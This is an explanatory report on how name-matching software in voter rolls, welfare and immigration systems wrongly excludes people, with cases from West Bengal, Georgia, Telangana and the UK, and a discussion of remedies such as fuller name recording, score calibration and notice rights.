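On 23 November, the Court told the tribunals to hear excluded voters first and defer challenges to people included on the roll. Roy's *West Bengal SIR* reports that the order also requires more tribunals and gives priority to Kolkata, where municipal elections are due. Free Press Journal's *West Bengal SIR* reports that a lawyer for the petitioners put the success rate at about 93% and warned that people removed from the roll might also lose food rations.

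### Georgia's exact-match rule

Georgia checked new voter applications against driver's licence records, or against federal records if the applicant gave part of a Social Security number. The name, date of birth and number had to match exactly, so a missing hyphen or one wrong letter could stop an application. For several years, the state cancelled applications if people didn't resolve the mismatch within 40 days.

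Civil rights groups that sued in 2016 said in their complaint that Georgia had cancelled nearly 35,000 voter registration applications in three years. About 64% of the applicants were Black, 14% were white, 8% were Latino and 5% were Asian American. Black people made up about a third of the state's population.

Georgia agreed in early 2017 to stop these cancellations, but its legislature soon passed a law that kept the exact-match requirement and gave applicants 26 months to resolve a mismatch. In October 2018, the Associated Press reported that 53,000 applications were on hold, nearly 70% of them from Black applicants. Brian Kemp, who oversaw the check as secretary of state, was also running for governor. His office blamed badly completed forms from a registration drive aimed at minority voters, and pointed out that people on hold could still vote if they showed photo identification.

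The group figures give each group's share of the failed applications, not the rate at which its applications failed. If Black applicants used handwritten forms more often than white applicants, clerks' errors in typing up those forms would explain part of the gap. The kind of error may also matter, because an exact rule rejects every small spelling change. In neighbouring North Carolina's register, such changes made up a larger share of forename changes among Black voters than among white voters.

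Outdated citizenship data caused far fewer of Georgia's holds than mismatched details did. Shortly before the 2018 election, a federal judge ordered the state to make voting easier for about 3,100 people listed in its records, correctly or not, as non-citizens. Their applications made up about 6% of those on hold. Most of the others had a mismatch in a name, date or number, but the totals don't show how many had each kind.

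Georgia changed its law again in 2019. Most applicants whose details don't match now join the roll and show identification when they first vote, but a citizenship mismatch can still keep someone off the roll. In 2022, another federal judge rejected a challenge to the remaining rules.

### Crosscheck's search for duplicate voters

Kansas launched Crosscheck in 2005 to find people registered in more than one state. By 2017, it was comparing about 98 million records from 28 states. It listed two registrations as a possible duplicate if they had the same first name, last name and date of birth, even if the middle names differed.

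Such a rule produces false matches mainly for people with common names. If the 25,000 women called Maria Garcia in the earlier example were all on the participating rolls, about 10,700 pairs of them would share a birth date. A name shared by only 100 people would produce 0.2 such pairs on average. A woman called Maria Garcia would, on average, share her name and birth date with about 250 times as many strangers as someone with the rarer name.

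Using records with partial Social Security numbers, the political scientist Marc Meredith and colleagues estimated in 2020 that if states acted on such lists by removing the older registration in each pair, they could impede about 300 legitimate votes for every double vote they prevented. Many of the affected voters would be people who had moved and still had an old registration on file, but removing the wrong record could also affect someone who had never moved.

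Evidence about ethnic groups is weaker. In 2016, the journalist Greg Palast estimated that Crosscheck's lists included one in six Hispanic voters, one in seven Asian American voters and one in nine Black voters in the participating states. He extrapolated from the lists of a few states, and the figures count possible duplicates, not false matches or removals. Surnames are less varied in these groups, however, so one would still expect unequal rates.

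Indiana passed a law in 2017 that let officials remove voters based on a Crosscheck match without first contacting them. Federal courts blocked it. Kansas had meanwhile stopped running the comparisons because of concerns about data security. In 2019 it settled a lawsuit over leaked voter details by agreeing not to resume the comparisons without better safeguards.

### Citizenship checks with SAVE

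American states have more recently started using SAVE, a federal system that checks immigration and citizenship status. Since 2025, election officials have been able to upload large files of voters and search by Social Security number as well as name and date of birth. A study published in December 2026 found that SAVE flagged 0.018% of voters as possible non-citizens, and that 22% of those flagged were citizens.

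The two percentages have different denominators. For every million voters checked, SAVE would flag about 180, of whom about 40 would be citizens. More than a fifth of the flags would therefore be wrong, but the average risk of being wrongly flagged would be only about 1 in 25,000. The risk could be much higher for naturalised citizens. If they made up a tenth of the voters checked and received all the wrong flags, their risk would be about 1 in 2,500.

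SAVE can wrongly flag a citizen by matching them to someone who isn't a citizen, or by finding the right person but returning an old status. Better name matching would not prevent the second error. Many immigrants receive a Social Security number years before they become citizens, and their Social Security record may still list them as foreign nationals after they naturalise.

The study's headline percentages don't separate the errors by cause, but the search method suggests that outdated records caused most of them. Even a search that uses only the last four digits of the Social Security number greatly reduces false matches. Among the 10,700 pairs of women called Maria Garcia with the same birth date, only about one pair would also share those four digits if the digits were random. When a name varies between records, SAVE is more likely to return no result than another person's citizenship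 status.

An earlier check in Texas produced the same kind of error on a much larger scale. In January 2019, state officials announced that about 95,000 registered voters had shown the driver's licence office documents identifying them as non-citizens. Within days, the officials found that about 25,000 of these voters should not have been on the list, largely because they had since become citizens. Texas withdrew the list that April and agreed to flag people in future only if they had registered to vote before showing the licence office that they weren't citizens. This date comparison removes many outdated records but doesn't change how the software matches names.

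## How errors build up across a chain of checks

Someone who applies for welfare, a visa or a bank account usually has to pass several checks, with later checks relying on the results of earlier ones. One office can therefore pass a wrong match to the next, and officials later in the chain may not know that the match was ever in doubt.

### One application, five stages

Suppose Mohammad Rafiqul Islam Mondal, the invented man with four different database records, loses his job and applies for help with his rent.

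| Stage | What happens | What the next stage receives |
|---|---|---|
| Document reading | The software deletes Md as a doctor's title, and the name field has no room for Mondal | "Rafiqul Islam" |
| Name comparison | A property register, which has no dates of birth, lists a Rafiqul Islam in the same city. The software puts the probability of a match at 90% and accepts it | "Match" |
| Database lookup | The software adds the other man's flat to the applicant's file | "Owns a flat" |
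| Risk scoring | The applicant declared no property, so the score rises | "High risk: undeclared property" |
| Official's decision | The official sees the score and the reason for it | "Refused" |

Only the second stage produced an uncertain result, and the software discarded the probability when it accepted the match. If it linked 1,000 applicants to properties at the same 90% probability, about 100 of the links would be wrong, but all 1,000 files would list the applicant as owning a flat. The risk model has no way to separate the wrong links from the right ones, so by the last stage a shortened name counts as evidence of dishonesty.

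### Adding up the failures

If each check wrongly fails a share p of people, and the n checks are independent, the share who fail at least one is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With five checks, a 1% failure rate at each becomes 4.9% overall, and a 4% rate becomes 18.5%. If two groups have these rates, the gap between them grows from 3 percentage points at each check to 13.6 points across the chain. An auditor who tested each check separately would find only the 3-point gap.

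A person who fails one name check is usually more likely to fail the next, but the formula assumes otherwise. If a man's passport says Mondal and his school certificate says Mandal, the same difference appears every time an office compares the two.

The table shows the effect on 10,000 people in the group with the 4% failure rate. In the middle row, a tenth of them have names that vary between records and fail each check 31% of the time, while the rest fail 1% of the time. In the last row, the same 4% of people fail every check.

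| Pattern of failures | Fail at least once | Fail at least twice | Fail at least three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1,846 | 148 | 6 |
| Partly shared | 1,285 | 501 | 177 |
| Wholly shared | 400 | 400 | 400 |

Each row contains 2,000 failures. When the failures share a cause, fewer people are affected, but each fails more checks. The 18.5% figure is therefore too high for most real chains, although the harm may be worse than it suggests, because someone who fails all five checks can't fall back on the others to prove who he is, as someone who fails only one often can.

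### When a second chance helps

A fallback can remove most failures if it relies on different evidence. Suppose everyone who fails a name comparison gets a fingerprint scan, which also fails 4% of the time but for unrelated reasons. Then 0.16% of people fail both attempts at a given check, and 0.8% fail at least one of the five checks. If the second attempt instead compares the same two spellings with the same software, the share who fail at least one check stays at 18.5%.

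Fallbacks can also help one group more than another. Suppose a clerk corrects 90% of the wrongful failures in the 1% group, but only half of those in the 4% group because the names are unfamiliar. The total failure rates across the chain fall to 0.5% and 9.6%, but the second is now 19 times the first, up from about four times.

### How Telangana's software merged records

Telangana, an Indian state with more than 30 million residents, issues food security cards that let poor families buy subsidised rice. A family isn't eligible if it earns too much, owns a car or business, or has a member in a regular job. Officials used to check this by visiting homes and inspecting documents. In 2016, the state began using Samagra Vedika, software it had first built for the Hyderabad police, in the food scheme. By 2018, it was using the software for most welfare schemes, according to Pulitzer Center's *How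 an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India’s Telangana* (2024), an investigation published with Al Jazeera.

Samagra Vedika, made by Posidex Technologies, combines up to 30 government databases into a profile of each resident. Amnesty International reports that the state had more than 380 million records to develop it with. Every database had names and addresses, but only some had dates of birth or fathers' names. The software appears to score pairs of records using all of these fields and phone numbers. Software of this kind then groups the records it attributes to one person.

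When an official looks up an applicant, Samagra Vedika searches the linked records for anything that breaks the eligibility rules. If it matches the applicant closely enough to a car owner, it tags the applicant as ineligible.

The more databases the software searches, the more chances it has to make a false match. If each of 30 databases had an independent 0.5% chance of adding a stranger's record to a profile, about 14% of profiles would contain at least one. Not all of those records would affect eligibility, but the ones that did would nearly always count against the family, because the checks are for cars, businesses and jobs.

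### Bismillah Bee and the car

Bismillah Bee, a 67-year-old widow, peels garlic for a living and shares a three-room house in a Hyderabad slum with 12 relatives. Her family's ration card had let them buy up to 12 kilograms of rice at 1 rupee a kilogram, when the market price was about 40. The authorities cancelled the card in 2016. They held her renewal application for four years and rejected it in 2021 because the software listed the family as owning a car.

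Her husband, Syed Ali, was a rickshaw puller dying of cancer. The software had confused him with a car owner named Syed Hyder Ali. The comparators described earlier would score the two names very differently.

| Comparator | Syed Ali / Syed Hyder Ali |
|---|---|
| Levenshtein | 0.57 |
| Jaro–Winkler | 0.91 |
| Token comparison, ignoring unmatched parts | 1.00 |

Posidex hasn't published its formula, so it isn't clear how Samagra Vedika scored them. But software that tolerates a missing middle name, as West Bengal's should have for Tapan Kumar Roy, will also tend to link Syed Ali to Syed Hyder Ali unless it gives enough weight to other details.

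Bee had to prove that the car wasn't her husband's. With help from ASEEM, a non-profit organisation, she obtained the car's registration number and found the real owner. Officials accepted that the software had made a mistake, but then refused her application again, this time saying her family's income was too high. The Pulitzer Center investigation found that this was also untrue. No official had visited her home. She was still waiting for a card in January 2024, more than seven years after losing the old one.

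Maher Bee, another Hyderabad resident, applied for a card in 2018. Officials rejected her in 2021 on the grounds that she owned a car, although her family had none and polio had left her husband unable to drive. In November 2023, the Telangana High Court found her eligible, but only when the state next issued new cards.

### How many families lost food wrongly

Between 2014 and 2019, Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million food security cards and rejected 142,086 new applications without notice. In April 2022, India's Supreme Court ordered the state to use field visits to check the cancellations made since 2016. The state received 491,899 applications for a recheck. By July 2022, it had processed 205,734 of them and approved 15,471, or 7.5% of those processed.

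The investigation treats 7.5% as a minimum for the share of cards wrongly rejected, but the figure covers only families who asked for a recheck and whose cases officials had processed, so it isn't the software's error rate. The state may have cancelled some of their cards for reasons unrelated to the software, and some families may have become eligible later. Other families may have moved away or given up. The rechecks could also have missed errors if officials were as reluctant to reverse a decision as they were in Bee's case.

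The state says that the software links a vehicle or house to the wrong person in less than 5% of cases, and that it has corrected most of these errors. This figure and the 7.5% figure could both be correct, because they have different denominators. However, if "cases" means the 1.9 million cancelled cards, 5% would be 95,000 families.

Jayesh Ranjan, the senior official in Telangana's IT department, defended Samagra Vedika as transparent and accountable, and said that in-person checks had depended on officials' discretion and led to corruption. Corruption in food schemes is a real problem, and Maher Bee herself buys subsidised rice that dealers have diverted and resold at a higher price. Ranjan also said that departments had tested the system on samples in several places and found "very high levels of accuracy", but the state hasn't published the tests. It also refused to release the source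 code or data formats, because Posidex had rights over them.

### What Amnesty could and couldn't establish

Amnesty International spent a year trying to test the software independently. It couldn't get access to Samagra Vedika, so it planned to test EntityMatch, the general-purpose Posidex product that the system is based on. The researchers would have submitted invented records, including some true duplicates, and checked which ones the software linked. They wanted to know how accurately it found duplicates, whether it arbitrarily excluded eligible families, and whether it excluded some groups more than others.

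Amnesty never ran the test because access to EntityMatch cost too much. It described what data the system used and how such software generally works, relying mainly on the state's presentations and on information requests by journalists and other researchers. It couldn't establish the match threshold, the error rates or whether the errors affected any group more than others. Nobody outside the state and Posidex appears to know whether families with common Muslim names, such as Syed Ali's, are more likely to be linked to a stranger's car.

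Amnesty found a reason to expect a loose threshold. The state has to justify the system's cost, which it can do by finding ineligible claimants. The state's presentation to the World Bank listed financial savings first and mentioned false accusations of fraud much later. This is evidence of an incentive, but it doesn't show which threshold the developers chose.

### Merged records at the UK Home Office

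Britain's Home Office has had a similar problem with immigration records. In March 2024, the Guardian reported on leaked internal documents showing that a Home Office database listed more than 76,000 people with incorrect names, photographs or immigration status. The documents described "merged identities", in which the system had wrongly linked the personal details and biometrics of two or more people. Some of those affected had trouble proving their right to work, rent a home or receive free health care.

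These failures are almost perfectly correlated. If an employer, a landlord and a hospital each run a separate check but rely on the same merged record, they will all get the same wrong answer. An employer who sees a stranger's photograph on an official record has little reason to suspect a database error.

A physical residence permit issued before two records merged would still show the right person. The Home Office has since replaced these permits with online records, so many migrants have lost that fallback. The 76,000 figure doesn't show how many of the mistakes involved similar names. Some could have other causes, such as a caseworker attaching a document to a relative's file.

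### From the voter roll to the ration card

On 4 June 2026, West Bengal's food department applied decisions made for the voter roll to the subsidised food scheme, ordering inspectors to remove people who had lost their place on the roll. The order covered voters recorded as dead, absent, moved or registered twice, and those whom judges had excluded after the software flagged a discrepancy, sometimes only a difference in spelling.

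The Reporters' Collective obtained the order, which required inspectors to check only whether the person had appealed against the deletion and whether they had applied for Indian citizenship. Inspectors were to recommend everyone else for removal. Neither check tests whether the original match was wrong or whether the family is poor. Inspectors had until 15 June to finish. A minister had already announced similar conditions for a cash benefit for women.

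The exemption for people who have appealed helps only those who know about it and choose the right procedure. Judges excluded about 2.7 million people, and the Election Commission has counted about 2.2 million appeals by excluded voters, so at least half a million had apparently not appealed. Umme Salma had applied to rejoin the roll as a new voter instead of appealing. Calcutta High Court's *Umme Salma Vs. The State of West Bengal* (2026) records her claim that her ration dealer told her she would probably lose her food unless she could show a pending appeal.

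The state told the court that her card was still active and her fears had no basis. On 28 July, the judge barred officials from acting against her rations without the court's permission. He did not decide whether the state can stop someone's rations because they were deleted from the voter roll.

Other challenges to the policy moved between courts. In June, a farm workers' union asked the Supreme Court to intervene, warning that between 3.5 and 6 million ration cards could become inactive if the state applied the policy mechanically. Bar and Bench's *Plea claims people not getting rations after West Bengal SIR exclusion* reports the union's argument that the state was using election data to decide an unrelated matter. The judges sent the union to the Calcutta High Court. On 1 July, that court asked the state for a report (IANS, *Calcutta HC seeks Bengal govt report on ration, Annapurna Yojana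 coverage*, 2026) but refused to suspend the policy in the meantime. *Denial Of Ration Benefits Due To SIR Deletion* (Das, 2026) reports that the court noted that no affected person had objected.

Two weeks later, the Supreme Court remarked during a hearing that excluded voters would remain entitled to benefits such as rations, The Wire reported. In May, it had ruled that the consequences of such a deletion are "confined to electoral consequences alone". Yet in August it again said that complaints about rations belonged in the High Court. On 23 November, it asked the state to respond to the allegations, the Hindi newspaper Jagran reported. The petitioner had asked the court to state explicitly that deletion doesn't cancel benefits, and argued that a "one line clarification" would help a great deal (Jain (2026), in *Petitioner Urges Supreme Court To Clarify SIR Deletion Won't Lead To Denial*).

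None of these sources gives a reliable count of people who have lost food. The union's figure is a forecast, and Salma's card was still working when she went to court. Estimates of how many deletions were wrong also conflict. A lawyer told a July hearing that tribunals had decided about 38,000 appeals and restored nearly 70% of the voters, according to The News Minute's *SC says Election Commission can delete voters, but cannot decide citizenship*. The official success rate for 7 August was 91%. The two rates can't both be right if they count the same appeals, because reaching 91% would have required voters to win about 49,000 of the next 45,000 cases.

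Besides welfare, the deletions have affected visa and passport applications. ThePrint reports that one father couldn't apply for a US visa for his child's medical treatment. LiveLaw reports that a medical student was refused a passport because his mother's name was no longer on the roll, so a decision about her blocked his application. The High Court told the tribunal to decide that case within two weeks. The Wire reports that in another case, a judge declined to tell the passport office to issue a man's passport soon, and remarked that clearing all the appeals "could take 21 years".

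### Why reviewers confirm the software's mistakes

A human reviewer can correct a wrong match only with information that the software lacked or misused. An official whose screen shows "owns a car" can't see that the record belongs to Syed Hyder Ali. Someone who sees both men's names, addresses and dates of birth has a better chance of catching the error, though reviewers can also misjudge names, as they did in the Texas study.

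Telangana's rules made it easier to agree with the software, Samagra Vedika, than to overrule it. Officials had to consult it before deciding, and they had to supply reasons and evidence to reject its result but not to accept it, even when it was wrong.

Heavy workloads have a similar effect. In West Bengal, about 700 judicial officers had roughly 6 million cases to decide, according to Deccan Herald. The Calcutta High Court told the Supreme Court that they were deciding 175,000 to 200,000 a day. If all 700 were working, each decided 250 to 286 cases a day, or less than two minutes per case in an eight-hour day. In that time, an officer can see that two spellings differ but can rarely find out why.

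Voters may still face exclusion after officials clear them. In about 7,000 polling areas, the Election Commission has asked to exclude every voter whom officials had cleared, according to Hindustan Times' *In 7k WB booths, all cleared voters face EC exclusion plea* (2026).

Experiments show that people defer to automated advice even when they have time and better information. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) asked students to monitor a simulated flight, some with a computer that was usually right. When the computer gave a wrong instruction, the students followed it 65% of the time, although accurate gauges in front of them contradicted it. When it failed to report a problem, they missed the problem 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students working without it. In medicine, a review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012), *Automation bias*, found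 that wrong advice from software raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%.

People may defer to other people as much as they defer to software. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments with 2,854 people in the Netherlands, including 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. Replacing the software's recommendation with a clerk's might therefore not make the next official more sceptical.

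None of these experiments tested name matching, but the flight study gives a rough idea of how little a final review might help. If reviewers upheld 65% of wrong failures at each of the five independent checks, the share of people who failed at least once would fall from 4.9% to 3.2% in the first group and from 18.5% to 12.3% in the second. The reduction would be smaller if reviewers upheld the same people's failures each time, as they might if they all saw the same two spellings.

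## Ways to reduce the gap and what each costs

Remedies tend to work better early in the process, because an official at the end can do little if the screen shows only two different spellings. Recording names more fully makes it easier to tell which of a group's paired records belong to the same person, and so can reduce both missed matches and false ones. Lowering the match threshold reduces missed matches but adds false ones.

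### Recording names more fully

A form can ask for the full name in one box, as the person writes it, and then for former names, other names in use and the name in its original script. This would have kept Mondal on the tax office's card and Lima in Beatriz's benefits record. Fuller names mainly prevent missed matches. The original script can also prevent false matches, because it distinguishes Sālim from Salīm and separates the two surnames spelled Chiu.

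The evidence that better forms narrow gaps between groups is indirect. Doidge and colleagues think linkage quality depends more on data quality and the available staff and computing power than on the choice between rules, scores and trained models. Better recording shrank the gap between Chinese/Other and white patients in English hospital data, but the matching rules in that study didn't use names.

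Recording names in their original script has several drawbacks. It helps only if both databases hold the script, and many offices have nobody who can type or check it. One surname can have two forms, such as the traditional 黃 and the simplified 黄, which a computer treats as different characters. The script also hints at a person's origin to anyone who opens the file, including an official inclined to discriminate. Adding a field for it to new forms doesn't fix old records, such as West Bengal's 2002 electoral roll.

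Former names and aliases are easier to add. *Creating a Powerful Platform to Explore Health in a Correctional Population*, a Canadian linkage study, added a separate record for each surname or alias a person had used, repeating the same first name, sex, date of birth and postal code. Even an exact-match rule could then find someone under an old surname. But people may have good reasons not to disclose a former name, so the question should be optional and staff should see the answer only if they need it.

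### Comparing several versions of a name

Software can also generate alternative spellings itself, such as the Pinyin and Wade–Giles versions of a Chinese surname, and compare each one. Each added spelling makes the software more likely to find a true match, but also more likely to match the wrong person.

Suppose surnames agree in 45% of a group's true pairs and 0.2% of its pairs of different people (the u-probability). Agreement then adds log₂(0.45/0.002), or 7.8 points, to a pair's score. If the software tries three versions of each surname, agreement might rise to 95% of true pairs and about 0.6% of pairs of different people. Agreement would then add only 7.3 points, but about twice as many true pairs would receive them. If the software didn't update the u-probability from 0.2%, it would add 8.9 points and overstate the odds of a match threefold.

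Ignoring the order of names helps when somebody enters a first name and surname in the wrong boxes. *Accuracy of Probabilistic Linkage Using the Enhanced Matching System* describes a test that linked laboratory records to case notifications without using NHS numbers, then used those numbers to check the results. After manual review, the method had missed only five of 1,071 true matches, and several of the five had the first name and surname switched. But ignoring order also matches Thomas James to James Thomas, who may be somebody else. Subtracting a few points from the match score for a swap, instead of ignoring it, limits these false matches.

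Rules for particular languages can recognise variants that general formulas miss. *An Introduction to Probabilistic Record Linkage with a Focus on Linkage Processing* cites sound codes that del Pilar and Bailón designed for Spanish names in 2016. Somebody has to write and maintain such rules for each language, and the software has to select the right ones, which is hard with a name like Lee that occurs in several languages. Romanising names can cause too many false matches, so OpenSanctions does it only for some scripts.

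Privacy measures can rule out all of these comparisons. If names are replaced with irreversible codes, Mondal and Mandal become two unrelated codes, and a formula can't compare their spellings. Britain's Office for National Statistics has replaced names this way before linking records, according to Gilbert and colleagues, who call the practice controversial because it makes errors related to names hard to measure.

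### Adding evidence besides the name

Matching on more identifiers can reduce both errors, and some combinations don't need a name. *ADGN* (2017) tested matching on address, date of birth, gender and name in a very large Texas database. Records that agreed on any three of the four were very likely to be correctly linked. Someone whose address, date of birth and gender agree can therefore be found regardless of how a clerk spelled their name.

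That combination fails to match people who have moved, and it can merge the records of same-sex twins. It also requires organisations to collect and share more personal data. Doidge and colleagues complain that the push to collect less data makes linkage less certain and can defeat its own purpose, because an organisation can't reliably exclude people who have opted out if it doesn't know which records are theirs.

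Extra evidence can also be used to rule out a match. Pavani, Aluri and colleagues (2026), in *Entity Resolution in Practice*, tested a matching system at Walmart on six collections of up to 5 million records. They recommend reducing missed matches and false matches separately instead of moving a shared threshold. They suggest searching for candidates in more varied ways to find more true matches, and using firm rules that reject a pair whatever its score to prevent false ones. A rule rejecting pairs with different birth dates would have cleared Sergio Ramirez, but it would cause missed matches for people whose birth dates officials had guessed or mistyped.

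### Lowering one group's threshold

If better evidence isn't available, an organisation might accept weaker matches for the group that suffers most from missed ones. In an invented example, match scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Pairs of different people average 0 and true pairs average d, so d measures how well the software separates them. With a threshold of t:

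missed match rate = Φ(t − d)

false match rate = Φ(−t)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Group A has a d of 5. Group B's names vary more between records, so its d is 4. Each group has 1,000 true pairs and 100,000 pairs of different people.

| Group | Threshold | Missed matches | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 23 (2.3%) | 135 (0.1%) |
| B | 3 | 159 (15.9%) | 135 (0.1%) |
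| B | 2 | 23 (2.3%) | 2,275 (2.3%) |

With the same threshold, the groups have equal false match rates, but the software misses seven times as many of Group B's true matches. Lowering Group B's threshold to 2 equalises the missed matches but gives Group B 17 times as many false matches. Each additional true match comes with about 16 false matches.

No pair of thresholds can equalise both rates here. Equal false match rates require the same t in both groups, and with the same t, equal missed match rates require the same d. The organisation could equalise both only by deliberately making worse decisions about Group A, which would help nobody. Real scores don't follow neat bell curves, so two groups' rates sometimes coincide at one setting, though it may be a setting nobody would want to use. Moslemi and Milani found a matcher that did better for one group at some false match rates and worse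 at others.

The organisation could instead send Group B's pairs that score between 2 and 3 to a clerk. Reviewing all 2,276 at ten minutes each would take 379 hours. If the clerk had documents that settled each case, the organisation would find the extra 136 matches without the extra false ones. A clerk with only the two names would be guessing, and might reject true matches, as the Texas reviewers did.

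The National Academies' *Improving State Voter Registration Databases* (2010) advises that checks of a voter roll against lists of felons or dead people need a low false match rate to protect eligible voters, but calls the exact rate "a policy choice". Lowering Group B's threshold would be a poor choice for such a check, even if it equalized the groups' missed match rates.

### Calibrating the scores

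Moslemi and Milani adjust the matcher's scores so that two groups' scores follow the same distribution. This requires knowing each pair's group and score, but not whether the pair is a true match, and the matcher doesn't need retraining. They call the adjustment calibration, a word that usually means adjusting scores so that, for example, 90% of pairs scoring 0.9 are true matches.

They illustrate it with 15 pairs, nine from the majority and six from the minority, and a new majority pair that scores 0.34.

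1. The software adds a little random noise to the 15 scores to break ties, then ranks each group's scores from highest to lowest.
2. It finds where the new pair would rank in its own group. A score of 0.34 would come sixth of nine, two-thirds of the way down.
3. It looks up the score at that rank in each group. The majority's sixth score is 0.31, and two-thirds of the way down the minority's list is its fourth score, 0.46.
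4. It averages the two, weighted by the groups' sizes: 0.6 × 0.31 + 0.4 × 0.46 = 0.37.

The pair's score therefore rises from 0.34 to 0.37. After every pair has gone through these steps, roughly the same share of each group's pairs will exceed any given threshold.

Accepting equal shares of each group's pairs is often the wrong goal. If 20% of one group's pairs are true matches and 10% of the other's are, equal shares force the software to miss matches in the first group or accept false ones in the second. Moslemi and Milani therefore developed a second version, which divides pairs into likely matches and likely non-matches by finding two clusters of scores, then calibrates each set separately. In the earlier example, the new pair is a likely non-match, and its score becomes 0.33.

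The table shows results for a neural matcher called HierGAT on product records, with Microsoft products as the minority group. Each figure is the gap between the groups in percentage points, averaged over all thresholds.

| Error | Before | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed matches | 15.0 | 26.2 | 6.2 |
| False matches | 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.2 |

The first version widened the gap in missed matches, and the second more than halved it. Neither did much harm to the matcher's ability to rank true pairs above false ones. In the reported results, the ranking score, where 100 is perfect, fell by at most 1.01 points with the first version and 0.28 with the second.

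The adjustment works only if the sample of scores comes from records like those the software will process. With a sample from the matcher's training data, the first version cut the gap in acceptance rates on product records from 8.9 points to 1.1. On song records, the same approach left one matcher's gap at 13.8 points and widened another's from 10.8 to 13.9. A bank that calibrated on last year's customers could have the same problem if its customer base changed.

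Moslemi (2024), in *Threshold-Independent Fair Matching through Score Calibration*, also tried moving scores only part of the way, by whatever amount gave the smallest gap. With one matcher, this cut the gap in missed matches between printers and other products from 31.8 points to 16.1, with almost no loss of accuracy. With two others, the gap was smallest with no adjustment. Choosing the amount requires pairs already known to match or not match, which most organisations lack.

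None of these tests used ethnic groups. More fundamentally, calibration can't raise Group B's d from 4 to 5, because it keeps each group's pairs in the same order, apart from the random noise. Applying one threshold to calibrated scores therefore amounts to giving each group its own threshold. The software also has to know which group each pair belongs to whenever it makes a decision.

### The dispute over using ethnicity

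One argument for using ethnicity in matching is that weights based on age, sex and ethnic group removed most of the missed matches in the simulation of English hospital records. Ignoring ethnicity also treats groups unequally, because average weights mostly reflect the largest group's records.

One objection is that few databases record ethnicity reliably, so the software would often have to guess it from the name. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026) notes that such guesses are least accurate for the groups that census and voter data represent worst. *ℓBISG* (2026) shows how rough they can be. It tested surname lists on Florida's voter file, listing a surname under a group if at least 30% of people with that name in the census belonged to it.

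| Group | Members whose surname was on the list | People on the list who belonged to the group |
|---|---|---|
| White | 28% | 79% |
| Black | 33% | 46% |
| Hispanic | 50% | 82% |
| Asian | 42% | 64% |

If an office used the Black list to decide who got a lower threshold, two-thirds of Black voters would not get one, and more than half of the people who did would not be Black. Raising the cut-off to 60% makes the list 85% accurate but reduces its coverage to 7% of Black voters.

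Discrimination law is another obstacle to setting separate thresholds for each group. In Britain, treating someone less favourably because of race is direct discrimination, and a good purpose generally doesn't justify it. A uniform rule that puts one group at a disadvantage is indirect discrimination, which is lawful if the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. American courts apply their strictest test when governments classify people by race. Group B's lower threshold would be hard to defend to someone in that group whose benefits stopped because of a false match that the higher threshold would have prevented. An organisation would also have to defend a uniform threshold known to miss far more of one group's matches, but it would have more room to argue.

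An organisation can avoid much of the dispute by using ethnicity to measure errors but not to decide individual cases. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) describes a way to measure errors without assigning anyone to a group. The method uses a person's surname and location to estimate the probability that they belong to each group, then counts someone who is 70% likely to be Hispanic as 0.7 of a person in the Hispanic error rate. It assumes that surname and location are unrelated within each group, which the paper concedes is probably untrue. Audits of name matching have a further problem, because the same unusual spelling can cause a missed match and change the estimated ethnicity.

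Even a simple audit can be hard to arrange because, to protect privacy, the team that links records often sees names but not ethnicity, while the researchers who use the results see ethnicity but not names. Gilbert and colleagues recommend that linkage teams pass on match scores and publish error rates for important subgroups.

Grouping names by script or structure could avoid the need to guess ethnicity. Lam and colleagues suggest testing groups based on writing system, language family or type of name, because these relate more directly to how names vary. The software could apply one rule to everyone with two surnames and another to everyone with a single name, whatever their ancestry, and could often tell the structure from the record. The tests of Hindi and Marathi names offer some support, since the script made a large difference to one language model's errors and the person's origin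 made almost none.

No study appears to have compared the two kinds of grouping for record linkage. A name's structure is easy to misread when a form has dropped a surname. A rule for single names would also mostly affect people from a few regions, so a court might still treat it as indirect discrimination. But the rule would be easier to justify, because the organisation could show exactly which error it prevents.

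### Notice, time to respond and corrections

The software will always make some errors, so the people affected need a way to stop them. The simplest protection is never to refuse or remove anyone because of a name alone, as the withdrawn American opinion on name-only matching advised for credit agencies. This prevents harm from false matches, but some list entries contain little more than a name, so an organisation may have to investigate before it can act.

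A useful notice shows both versions of the name, where the second record came from and what the organisation plans to do. Such a notice would have helped both Ramirez and Bismillah Bee. Showing the other record could expose a stranger's details, though a partial address or year of birth is often enough. Giving notice is harder in sanctions cases, where a warning could let a listed person move money.

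What happens to people who don't reply in time matters as much as how long they have to reply. Under Georgia's old 40-day limit, someone could lose their vote because a letter went missing. Keeping people on the roll, or continuing their payments, until an official decides protects them from this, but it costs money. If an office flagged 1,000 claimants and 90% of the flags were right, one more month of payments would protect 100 eligible people and pay 900 ineligible ones.

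A correction has to reach every database that used the match. This is much easier if the organisation keeps the original records separate and stores each link with its score, date and source. Doidge and colleagues recommend keeping uncertain links and their scores so that researchers can test their results, and an agency could use the same information to undo a mistake. Removing one false link may mean rechecking the whole group of records it joined, and Pavani and colleagues warn that a group can contain hundreds of records. The organisation also has to record that the two people are different, or the software may link them again the next time it runs.

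### What UK, EU and US rules require

Britain changed its rules on automated decisions on 5 February 2026, when the rest of section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* came into force. The main rules apply to decisions that have a legal or similarly significant effect and are made without "meaningful human involvement". An organisation that makes such a decision must tell the person affected about it and let them respond, get a human to intervene and contest the result.

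The rules are stricter if the decision relies even partly on ethnicity data. Software can decide alone only if the person explicitly consents, or if a contract or the law calls for the decision and there is a substantial public interest. An office that used ethnicity data to make its matching more accurate could therefore face tighter limits.

Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from a ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, objected that the change removed people's right not to have computers alone make significant decisions about them, except where the decision uses sensitive data. The effect depends heavily on what counts as meaningful human involvement, which ministers can define by regulation. A good test of any definition would be whether it includes an official who spends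 29 seconds on each notice, as some in West Bengal may have done.

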